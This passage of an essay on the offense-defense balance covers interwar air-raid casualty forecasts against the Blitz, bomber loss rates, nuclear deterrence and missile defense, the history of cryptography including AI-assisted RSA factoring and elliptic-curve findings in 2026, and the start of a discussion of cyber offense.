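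Baldwin concluded that the only defense was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own. He also predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization. This prediction needs a separate test from his prediction that bombers would get through, because bombers could get through without wiping out European civilization.

### How officials arrived at 600,000 deaths

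In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, was considering whether to compensate British civilians for air raid injuries. It assumed a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. Planners got such numbers by multiplying the expected tonnage of bombs by a fixed number of casualties per ton, according to *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy (1950).

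The multiplier came from the First World War. Titmuss gives the data in another chapter, *The Expected Attack*. German raids dropped about 300 tons on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, including 1,413 deaths, which is 16 casualties per ton. London's rate was higher, at 52 per ton for sixteen night raids and 121 for two day raids. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 per ton for crowded cities, with a third of the casualties killed. The 1937 estimate therefore depended on eighteen raids by about 128 aircraft. By then, most senior civil officials no longer knew where the number came from. After raids on Barcelona in March 1938, the government's Air Raid Precautions Department adopted a higher ratio of 72 casualties per ton.

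The expected tonnage kept growing, from 75 tons a day in 1922 to 150 in 1934 and 644 in 1937. The committee's casualty figures imply about 600:

600 tons × 50 casualties × 60 days = 1,800,000 casualties

A third of these is 600,000 deaths.

The planners expected a catastrophe even though they assumed that the defense would do fairly well at stopping bombers. They calculated that German bombers could carry 2,250 tons of bombs a day and subtracted a third for those that would attack France. They then cut the remaining 1,500 tons by more than half to allow for fighters, guns, bad weather, breakdowns and British counterattacks.

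### What the Blitz did

Germany bombed British cities by night from 7 September 1940 to 16 May 1941, in what Britons call the Blitz. Most counts of the dead fall between 40,000 and 43,000. The historian Richard Overy, in an article reprinted in *The Blitz*, gives 41,480. The daily averages are:

Forecast: 600,000 / 60 = 10,000 deaths a day

Blitz: 41,480 / 252 ≈ 165 deaths a day

The forecast was about 60 times too high. Even in the worst month, September 1940, the average was about 230 a day. *The expected holocaust* (2008), a post on historian Brett Holman's blog Airminded, uses the even more pessimistic official assumptions of about 1938 and finds that the predicted attack was roughly 100 times as intense as the worst month.

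Part of the error was a fivefold overestimate of tonnage. The planners had expected 600 tons a day, but the German records in *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities* add up to about 30,600 tons in major night raids, or about 120 tons a day. The tonnage fell short even though the Germans by then had bases in France, much closer than the bases in Germany that the planners had assumed.

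The bombs that hit cities also killed fewer people than expected, partly because of shelters and evacuation. Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* estimates four to five deaths per ton in night raids on large cities. The planners' formula gave about 17, so it was too high by another factor of about four. After a raid on Belfast killed many people, residents learned to take cover as soon as the sirens sounded, and the next raid caused about a quarter as many casualties. Civil defense could have saved more people, since 51% of the families that stayed in the cities could not or did not take shelter, according to a survey Overy cites.

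The remaining factor of three seems to come mostly from bombs that missed. The Germans recorded 18,800 tons aimed at London in major raids, while British officials estimated that about 8,200 tons fell there. This breakdown is rough, because the two countries counted differently and neither set of records is complete.

The planners were also wrong about morale. A committee of psychiatrists suggested in 1938 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant three to four million cases in six months. London's police asked for 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds they expected to flee the city. Overy does describe a mass exodus of people from Plymouth, Hull and Southampton into the countryside, which in some places continued for months. But they mostly went on working. Two days after a raid destroyed much of Coventry's center, the authorities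 provided transport out for 10,000 people, and about 300 used it.

However, planners underestimated how many homes each ton of bombs would damage. They had given much thought to the need for coffins but almost none to housing. For every civilian killed, 35 lost the use of their homes, at least for a time.

### Did the bomber always get through?

At night, bombers nearly always got through. Sholto Douglas, who took over Britain's fighters in November 1940, reports in *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (1948) that the defenses claimed to have destroyed only 79 night bombers in the first two months of the Blitz. That was about 0.5% of the flights they believed the Germans had made, and Douglas thought such losses too small to deter anybody.

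*The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's air defense, reports that 449 of the 509 bombers Germany sent to Coventry on 14 November 1940 reached the city. British fighters flew 125 sorties that night. Their crews saw seven enemy aircraft, opened fire on two and shot down neither. Anti-aircraft guns brought down one bomber and perhaps a second.

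By then many people in Britain had come to believe the opposite of Baldwin's claim. Airminded's *It’s that quote again — IV* traces his phrase through British newspapers and finds that almost everybody who mentioned it in 1939 disagreed. According to one widely printed article that March, an enemy would be lucky to get one heavy bomber in ten within thirty miles of its target. At Coventry almost nine in ten reached their target, so the optimists of 1939 were wrong about night bombing. Baldwin had also been wrong to expect the end of civilization.

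By day the optimists had a better case, because of radar. From 1935 British scientists developed stations that sent out radio pulses and timed the echoes from aircraft, and by 1940 a chain of them along the coast could detect high-flying bombers up to about 100 miles away. Observers on the ground tracked the raids once they had crossed the coast. Staff in control rooms plotted the reports on a map and radioed the fighters where to go. Pilots could wait on the ground until they were needed and then climb toward a known position, so they had much less sky to search than Baldwin's calculation had assumed.

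The work was secret. In 1936 a member of parliament asked Baldwin, who was prime minister again, whether better defenses had proved his statement wrong. Hansard's *Air Defence* records his answer that there had been valuable progress and that it would not be in the public interest to say more.

On 9 September 1940 the Germans sent more than 200 bombers to London by day. Only about 90 got near their targets, according to *The Battle of Britain*, a table of daily operations. Douglas writes that by the end of October Britain had beaten off the day offensive, at least for the moment.

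The same system failed at night because it brought a fighter only to within a few miles of a bomber. A pilot could cover the remaining distance by sight in daylight, but in the dark he needed a radar set in his own aircraft, and those were scarce and unreliable until the spring of 1941. Fighter crews used them to detect bombers 25 times in February and 95 times in March. Douglas believed that he would soon have inflicted losses too heavy for the night raids to continue, but the Germans moved their bombers east to attack the Soviet Union before this could be tested. The official history calls the contest between night bombers and defenses a drawn battle "at best", but still judges that the offensive failed, because British industry and morale survived it.

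### Loss rates and the bombing of Germany

A bombing campaign requires repeated attacks, so bombers have to return home as well as reach their targets. Defenders can therefore defeat a campaign without stopping most of the bombers on any one night.

Britain's bomber losses on night raids against Germany stayed a little below 2% per raid for the first years of the war, according to a history reproduced on the website Back to Normandy. They rose once German ground stations could guide fighters to individual bombers and the fighters carried their own radar. An official Canadian history calls a 5% loss on one raid in early 1942 heavy. Partly because of such losses, Arthur Harris, the head of Britain's Bomber Command, gave his crews a week's rest from major raids. On 14 October 1943, American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt by day, without fighter escort for most of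 the way, and 60 of 291 did not return.

Small differences in these rates matter a great deal over a British crew's usual first tour of 30 raids. If a crew has the same chance of being lost every time, its chance of finishing is:

| Loss per raid | Example | Chance of surviving 30 raids |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | German night bombers, autumn 1940 | 86% |
| 2% | British night bombers, early in the war | 55% |
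| 5% | A heavy loss in early 1942 | 21% |
| 21% | Schweinfurt, October 1943 | 0.1% |

About four-fifths of the bombers sent to Schweinfurt came back, but the Americans still stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany. They resumed the deep raids in early 1944 with fighters that could escort the bombers for the whole trip, and these escorts then destroyed much of the German fighter force.

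Early British bombing was very inefficient. Overy calculates that in 1940 and 1941 Britain dropped ten tonnes of bombs for each German killed, while Germany dropped 1.3 tonnes for each Briton killed, because so many British bombs fell in open country. Later raids were far deadlier. Estimates of the number of Germans killed by bombing over the whole war run from about 350,000 to 500,000, and Bomber Command lost more than 50,000 of its own men.

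The bombing did not produce the collapse that Douhet had predicted, and Germany fought on until Allied armies had overrun most of it. German arms production rose until the middle of 1944, though it would probably have risen faster without the bombing. The attacks on fuel plants, which began in May 1944, did much more damage. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a postwar study, the output of aviation fuel from synthetic plants fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

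### Why nuclear missiles are different

In the summer of 1944 Germany began launching V-1s, small pilotless aircraft packed with explosives, at London. According to official figures in Time's *The Score for Robots*, Germany launched about 8,000 in the first 80 days, of which 2,300 reached their targets, and the attacks killed 5,817 people. The defenses improved quickly, and on 28 August they shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England.

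Early nuclear strategists pointed out that Londoners would not have celebrated that day if the other four had carried atomic bombs. Each V-1 that got through killed two or three people on average. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 killed between 90,000 and 140,000 people, at least twice as many as the whole Blitz. *The Blitz Companion* (Clapson, 2019) suggests that the atomic bombings may have hastened Japan's surrender, whereas the bombing of London failed to defeat Britain. Historians still disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed to the surrender.

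With weapons this destructive, a defender has to stop practically all of them. If it stops each warhead with probability q, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of stopping all N of them is

q^N

If a defense has a 95% chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of stopping all 100 in an attack is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. Russia has about 1,500 long-range warheads deployed, and a defense that stopped 99% of them would let about 15 through.

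These numbers make nuclear missiles the best historical example of offense dominance, at least when the defender's goal is to protect its cities. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, proposed that the United States deploy a missile defense only if adding to the defense cost less than the missiles an enemy would need to overcome the addition. This is in effect the strict test of whether offense dominates. Nobody has yet built a defense against intercontinental missiles that clearly passes it.

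### Missile defense up to 2026

Defenses against shorter-range weapons have worked fairly well. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* puts the claimed success rate of Iron Dome, Israel's system for intercepting simple rockets, at 80–90%. In June 2025 Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel said it stopped about 86% of those it tried to intercept, and about 30 people died.

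Intercontinental missiles are much harder to stop. Their warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. With no air to slow anything down, a light balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the defender has to tell them apart. Hitting the missile earlier, while its engine is still burning, avoids the decoys but leaves only a few minutes, so an interceptor would have to be nearby already. Satellites could carry interceptors, but they keep moving around the Earth, so the defender would need hundreds, perhaps more than a thousand, to have one within reach of a given launch site at all times.

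The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of hitting a real warhead, and the defenders fire four at each warhead. Their chance of stopping a given warhead is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%. Against ten warheads, they would use 40 of the 44 interceptors and have a 52% chance of stopping them all. This calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that diverts one will probably divert the other three.

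The American Physical Society, the main US organization of physicists, has reviewed US missile defense twice. In 2022 it found that after 65 years and over $350 billion, no system had proved effective against realistic intercontinental threats, as Responsible Statecraft reports in *New scientific review punctures myth of missile defense* (2022). The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The society's second study is *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, February 2025). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, to which Laura Grego also belongs, the study concluded that for the next 15 years no one should expect the current system to stop more than the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles.

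President Donald Trump announced a much larger system, Golden Dome, that May. Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* reports a price of $175 billion and a deadline of the end of his term. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, part of its 2026 assessment of US forces, argues that missile defense deters attacks and gives leaders more time and options in a crisis. An imperfect defense can still provide those benefits, and it could save a city by stopping two North Korean missiles or a single missile launched by accident. But Moric's *Dome of Delusion* (2025) notes that Golden Dome is also meant to protect the country against rivals of equal strength, and for that it would have to stop almost everything Russia or China could fire.

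### Peace by retaliation

Nuclear-armed states have not fought a full-scale war with one another, although none could protect its cities. The usual explanation is that each can retaliate even after a surprise attack. An attacker that destroys every enemy city still loses its own if a few enemy submarines survive.

This reverses the one-success argument, because the side that strikes first has to destroy nearly every weapon that could hit back, while the side that retaliates needs only a few to survive. Baldwin's point about the size of the sky also applies to the oceans, where a missile submarine is very hard to find.

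The threat can work even when retaliation is uncertain. Let G be what a leader would gain from a successful attack, L what the country would lose in retaliation, and r the chance that retaliation comes. Attacking is worthwhile only if

G > r × L

If an attacker would lose 100 times as much from the destruction of its cities as it would gain from attacking, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to cancel the gain. This calculation applies only to attackers that have something to lose and that the victim can identify.

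Missiles can therefore favor offense while making conquest very hard. Van Evera classes military conditions in the decades after 1945 as favoring defenders because he asks whether a state could take and keep another's territory. The same conditions favored attackers if the question is whether a state could prevent the destruction of its cities.

A country's missile defense could even weaken deterrence if it could stop the few enemy missiles that survived its first strike. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. President George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later to allow a limited defense against states such as North Korea, as the National Institute for Public Policy's *Defending America* recounts.

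Baldwin's version of retaliation failed in 1940. British bombers killed only about 950 Germans that year, far too few to frighten Hitler into stopping. Poison gas may be a better precedent for deterrence. British planners expected gas to make up a quarter of the bomb tonnage, and both sides had stocks of it, but neither dropped it on the other's cities.

### A short record and few decision-makers

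The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so by 2026 nuclear powers had gone 77 years without a major war against each other. By Fearon's count, great powers fought each other about once every 25 years in the nineteenth century. If the chance of such a war had stayed at 4% a year, the probability of 77 years without one would have been 0.96^77, or about 4%. The long peace is probably more than luck, although trade, alliances and the memory of two world wars may explain some of it. Nuclear weapons have not prevented smaller fights, such as those between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025.

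The same record is much weaker evidence about whether retaliation will keep working as a deterrent. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, there would have been a 46% chance of 77 years without one, so the record can't distinguish a 1% annual risk from one a hundred times smaller. Over a century, a 1% annual risk adds up to 63%.

Counting the years without nuclear war probably overstates the evidence, too, since most of the danger came in a few crises whose outcomes depended on a few people. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to use the torpedo, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty,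 judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. He had no way to be sure, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

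## Codemakers and codebreakers

In 1841 Edgar Allan Poe wrote that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve," a claim as sweeping as Baldwin's about bombers. Poe had some grounds for it, since he had invited readers of a Philadelphia newspaper to send him messages in their own ciphers and, by his own account, had solved nearly all of them.

The historical record supported him too. In the ninth century the Baghdad scholar al-Kindi explained how to solve a cipher that replaces each letter with another, by counting how often each symbol appears. Elizabeth I's agents deciphered the letters of Mary, Queen of Scots, and a court used them to convict her. The Vigenère cipher, which changes the substitution from letter to letter according to a keyword, was considered unbreakable until Charles Babbage and Friedrich Kasiski each found a way to break it in the mid-1800s.

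A huge number of possible keys does not protect a message if the attacker has a shortcut. Enigma, the cipher machine that German forces used in the Second World War, had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings, too many to try, but Polish mathematicians broke it, and the British at Bletchley Park built on their work. An Enigma machine never enciphered a letter as itself, and its operators often sent stock phrases, such as the openings of weather reports. Codebreakers guessed a phrase, worked out where in the message it could fit, and used machines to discard every setting that contradicted the guess.

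### What Shannon proved

Poe's claim is false, and the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved it in a paper he published in 1949. The proof concerns the one-time pad, a cipher that combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Someone who intercepts five enciphered letters can find a key that turns them into HOUSE, another that turns them into TRAIN, and one for every other five-letter word. All the keys are equally likely, so the interceptor learns nothing except the length. In symbols, for every message M and enciphered text C,

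P(M | C) = P(M)

and no amount of computing power changes that.

One-time pads are inconvenient because the sender and receiver must share a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever exchange. In the 1940s a Soviet printer duplicated some pages of key, which allowed American codebreakers to eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

Shannon also worked out how much text an attacker needs when the key is shorter than the message. A cipher that substitutes one letter for another has 26! possible keys, or about 2^88. English is so predictable that each letter of the message removes about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the key, so after 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters only one key gives readable English. Almost all modern encryption uses short keys, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could break it. The amount of computing needed to break it is its protection, which makes cryptography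 an unusually direct test of the offense-defense balance.

In the 1970s cryptographers found a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published one such system, RSA, in 1977. The recipient announces a number N that is the product of two large primes. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires knowing the two primes.

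Cryptographers also began testing ciphers in public. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited people worldwide to submit designs for a new encryption standard and to attack each other's designs. It chose a Belgian design from 15 candidates. That design became AES, which now encrypts much of the world's data. After 25 years, the best published attack on the full 128-bit version is only about four times faster than trying every key.

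### What one more bit costs

A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. Suppose an attacker can test a billion billion keys a second. To try every 128-bit key would take

2^128 / 10^18 ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 11 trillion years

or about 800 times the age of the universe. A user who finds this too risky can switch to 256-bit AES. That takes about 40% more computing and multiplies the attacker's search by another 2^128.

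This attacker has nearly every advantage the one-success argument assumes. It has a copy of the encrypted message, so it can test keys on its own computers without anyone noticing the failures, and it needs to succeed only once. Yet after a century of searching, it would have about a 1 in 100 billion chance of having found the key.

Attackers on RSA do better, because they can factor N instead of guessing. Modern methods look for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder after division by N. For example, take N = 1649:

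- 41² leaves a remainder of 32, and 43² leaves 200. Neither is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80².
- 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
- 1649 therefore divides (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194.
- The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

The hard part is finding enough remainders that split into small primes, since those are the ones that combine easily into squares. The number field sieve, the fastest published method for large N, uses algebra to keep the numbers small so that more of them split. Its running time grows roughly as

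exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This is much slower growth than 2^k, so RSA keys have to be longer than AES keys. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key method that uses points on a curve, gets by with shorter keys because its best published attacks are less efficient. NIST treats these key lengths, in bits, as roughly equal in strength:

| Symmetric key | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
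|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,024 | 160 |
| 112 | 2,048 | 224 |
| 128 | 3,072 | 256 |
| 256 | 15,360 | 512 |

Moving from 1,024-bit to 2,048-bit RSA adds 32 bits of strength, which multiplies the attacker's work by 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. The formula gives a smaller factor, about 1.2 billion. The user's slowest operation takes up to eight times as long, but still around a millisecond on an ordinary computer.

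### Where attackers have gained

The US government's earlier standard, DES, had a 56-bit key. IBM designed it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes for the government, persuaded the company that such a short key was enough. Critics warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could search all the keys in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a key-searching machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. The same machine would need 2^72 times as long to search all 128-bit keys, so lengthening the key was an easy remedy once people accepted that they needed it.

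Hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint, failed in a different way. Digital signatures rely on no one being able to make two files with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2^80 steps for the SHA-1 function. In 2017 researchers from Google and a Dutch institute did it in about 2^63, some 130,000 times fewer, because mathematicians had found a flaw in the design. Researchers had broken an older function, MD5, in 2004. Eight years later the Flame spyware was still exploiting MD5's weakness to pass as a Microsoft update, though better functions had long been available.

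Codemakers have sometimes been as overconfident as Poe. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, mostly because factoring methods had improved so much. Two years later a team used the number field sieve to factor a 130-digit number in a fraction of the computing time.

By February 2020 the factoring record had reached 829 bits, and it stayed there for six and a half years. Then AI coding agents helped break it twice in 16 days. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's agent Devin to factor an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, puts the strength of an RSA key that size at about 74 bits. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published both primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The agents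 adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026) reports that factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. By the formula above, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work, or 900 GPU-years, which is about a month for a company with 10,000 GPUs. A 2,048-bit number would take about a trillion GPU-years. These figures are rough because the formula ignores memory and other practical limits, but the 1,024-bit estimate agrees with Weis's view that many organizations with large GPU fleets could now break keys of that size.

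In November Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor 1,024-bit keys with fewer resources and reduced the resources needed to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits and up remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). From 1994 to 2026 the key length that attackers could factor grew by 470 bits. A user who moved from 1,024 to 2,048 bits added more than twice that in one upgrade.

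### Quantum computers and the new standards

Longer keys would not protect RSA from a large quantum computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method of factoring in which the number of steps grows only modestly with the length of N. The same method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built a machine big and reliable enough to run it on real keys, but estimates of the size required have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take eight hours on a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the requirement to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. In February 2026 the Australian company Iceberg Quantum proposed a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, though it needs more complicated connections between them. If that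 design works, theoretical advances alone have cut the number of qubits required about 200-fold in seven years.

AES is much less exposed. The best known quantum search reduces the work of trying 2^k keys to about 2^(k/2) steps, so doubling the key length restores the original security margin.

In 2016 NIST began looking for public-key systems that could withstand quantum computers. The ideas behind one candidate, SIKE, had survived more than a decade of study, and in July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for further review. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to break its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The largest version fell in under a day, so longer keys would not have helped much. The attack came when hardly anyone was relying on SIKE, which is a good argument for inviting attacks before adopting a standard.

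NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker in effect has to solve a large set of equations with small random errors added.

Adoption of post-quantum cryptography has been uneven. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, used post-quantum key agreement. Signatures are further behind because every device that checks them has to change. A US executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and to complete the transition by 2035, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

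Those dates may be too late for some secrets, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it takes to change systems, and z the years until an attacker can break the old ones. The owner is already too late if

x + y > z

If an organization needs five years to switch to new encryption and its records must stay secret for ten years, a break of its current encryption within the next 15 years would come too soon. Software makers can repair a program after an attack, but nobody can re-encrypt a copy that the attacker already has.

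### Hardness that nobody has proved

All these estimates assume that attackers don't have a much faster method. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even such a proof might not show that the encryption is secure, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy for the keys people actually use.

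AI has started to test such assumptions quickly. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released two disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) notes that the new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential and do not factor numbers.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems related to the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of independent cryptographers, explains that the attack is not practical because even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. The attack matters because the computation it needs grows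 much more slowly with the size of each structured block in the system than cryptographers had expected. The standards keep that size fixed and add more blocks instead. CIRG expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

A second discovery concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum standards, citing findings that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses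 did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

Experts disagreed about what the companies had found. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the NSA wanted operators to look for 256-bit curves but still allowed 384-bit curves and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. He concluded that the smaller curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred the same alternatives.

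Later reporting fits Valsorda's reading better. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, that Anthropic had known of it since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated it in November. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that an attacker would not need a quantum computer.

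As far as outsiders can tell, AI has weakened a deployed standard, but nobody has yet publicly used the weakness to break a full-size key or shown that doing so would take little computation. The weakness may have reduced the attacker's work from impossible to possible with a very large amount of computation, or by much less than that. Both companies seem to take it seriously, since they have moved their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

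This time, those who found the weakness gave defenders a head start of unknown length by warning them first. The NSA is considering limits on AI cryptography research, including security clearances and a requirement to submit significant findings to the agency first, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Secrecy about the weakness also makes it harder for defenders to know which systems to replace.

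Replacing them is slow. Hurst points to an earlier security upgrade to the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. US agencies had to adopt it by December 2009, but nearly seventeen years later some federal domains still lacked it. Adding a strong new signature system also doesn't help much while devices still accept the old one, because an attacker can forge the old kind of signature.

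A fast method of breaking a cryptographic standard would threaten everyone who uses it, whereas a burglar has to pick each lock separately. CIRG therefore recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrids usually need little extra computing. Like other layered defenses, they help less if their layers fail together, and a single advance in mathematics could break both schemes.

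### Ways around the mathematics

An attacker who can't break a cipher can look for a badly made key. In 2012 researchers recovered the private RSA keys of tens of thousands of network devices, because the devices had generated them with too little randomness. Some devices had chosen the same prime p. If two such devices publish N₁ = p × q₁ and N₂ = p × q₂, anyone can find p almost instantly, because it is the largest number that divides both. In 2017 another group found that security chips from the German company Infineon chose primes with a recognizable pattern, which made even some 2,048-bit keys practical to factor. America 2.0 notes that an AI system could break many real keys without an advance in factoring if it found more flaws of this kind.

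Governments have often preferred to compromise devices before they encrypt messages. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries. In 2020 French police put malware on the phones of EncroChat, an encrypted network popular with criminals, and read messages on the devices. Flaws in the software around encryption create many similar opportunities.

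People can also give secrets away without any help from an attacker. In March 2025 senior US officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The encryption worked, but one of the officials had added the editor of *The Atlantic* to the group by mistake.

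## Software flaws and network intrusions

Attackers rarely need to break encryption, because the software around it usually has flaws that are easier to exploit. A large program has millions of lines of code, and one mistake can let an attacker in. Once the maker knows about the mistake, it can release a patch, a change to the program that fixes it. But the patch protects only the computers where someone has installed it.

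The usual view is that all this gives attackers the advantage. Lohn's survey, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reports that scholars lean toward that view but have not reached a consensus. Its supporters cite how often intrusions succeed and how much defense costs. The research firm Gartner expected the world to spend about $213 billion on information security in 2025, surely far more than attackers spent.

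The spending comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The $213 billion is about 0.2% of annual world output, and it pays for protecting nearly every organization against every attacker. To test for offense dominance, we would need to know what an attacker spends to achieve a particular result, such as stealing one company's records, and what the defender spends to prevent it. Hardly anyone has those numbers. Lohn notes that estimates of an offensive operation's cost differ by a factor of a million.

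### Slayton and the cost of Stuxnet

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a professor at Cornell University, estimated the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for both sides. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, was malware that the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The Belfer Center's summary of her study, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, reports that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set back Iran's nuclear program by less than three months.

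The attackers spent most heavily on intelligence. To sabotage the centrifuges covertly, they had to know exactly how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person, so an intruder can't simply copy it from a computer and needs human spies to get it.

Slayton accepts that breaking into a network to copy information is fairly cheap, and that defenders of a very complex system are unlikely to find every flaw before attackers do. But she thinks attackers have succeeded mostly because their goals are simpler and because defenders manage their systems badly. Fearon would count bad management as part of the balance of power, since it weakens one defender without making defense harder in general.

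A single case is weak evidence, though. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, a review of her article, Valeriano (2017) called Stuxnet a likely outlier because Natanz was a hardened plant with no connection to outside networks. The costs are also open to dispute, since in an earlier cost model Iran spent seven dollars for every dollar the attackers spent.

Slayton herself points out that the fate of Iran's nuclear program was worth far more to both sides than what they spent on Stuxnet or on defending against it. An attacker with that much at stake may go ahead even if defense is much cheaper than attack.

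Her result is also compatible with attackers being ahead overall. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five levels for measuring the balance, from one system facing one threat up to cyberspace as a whole, and argues that offense has the advantage at the top level. An isolated nuclear plant can be very hard to attack while millions of ordinary companies remain easy targets.

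### Nine arguments for each side

Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that attackers do. This table groups them by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Why defenders might have the advantage | Why attackers might have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the network | Defenders design it, can watch what happens on it, can run powerful computers on it and can limit the damage an intruder could do | Targets have to be easy to find in order to serve their users |
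| Attempts and timing | An attacker must get past every defense, and attacks take time | An attacker needs only one success, and chooses the victim, the moment and the goal |
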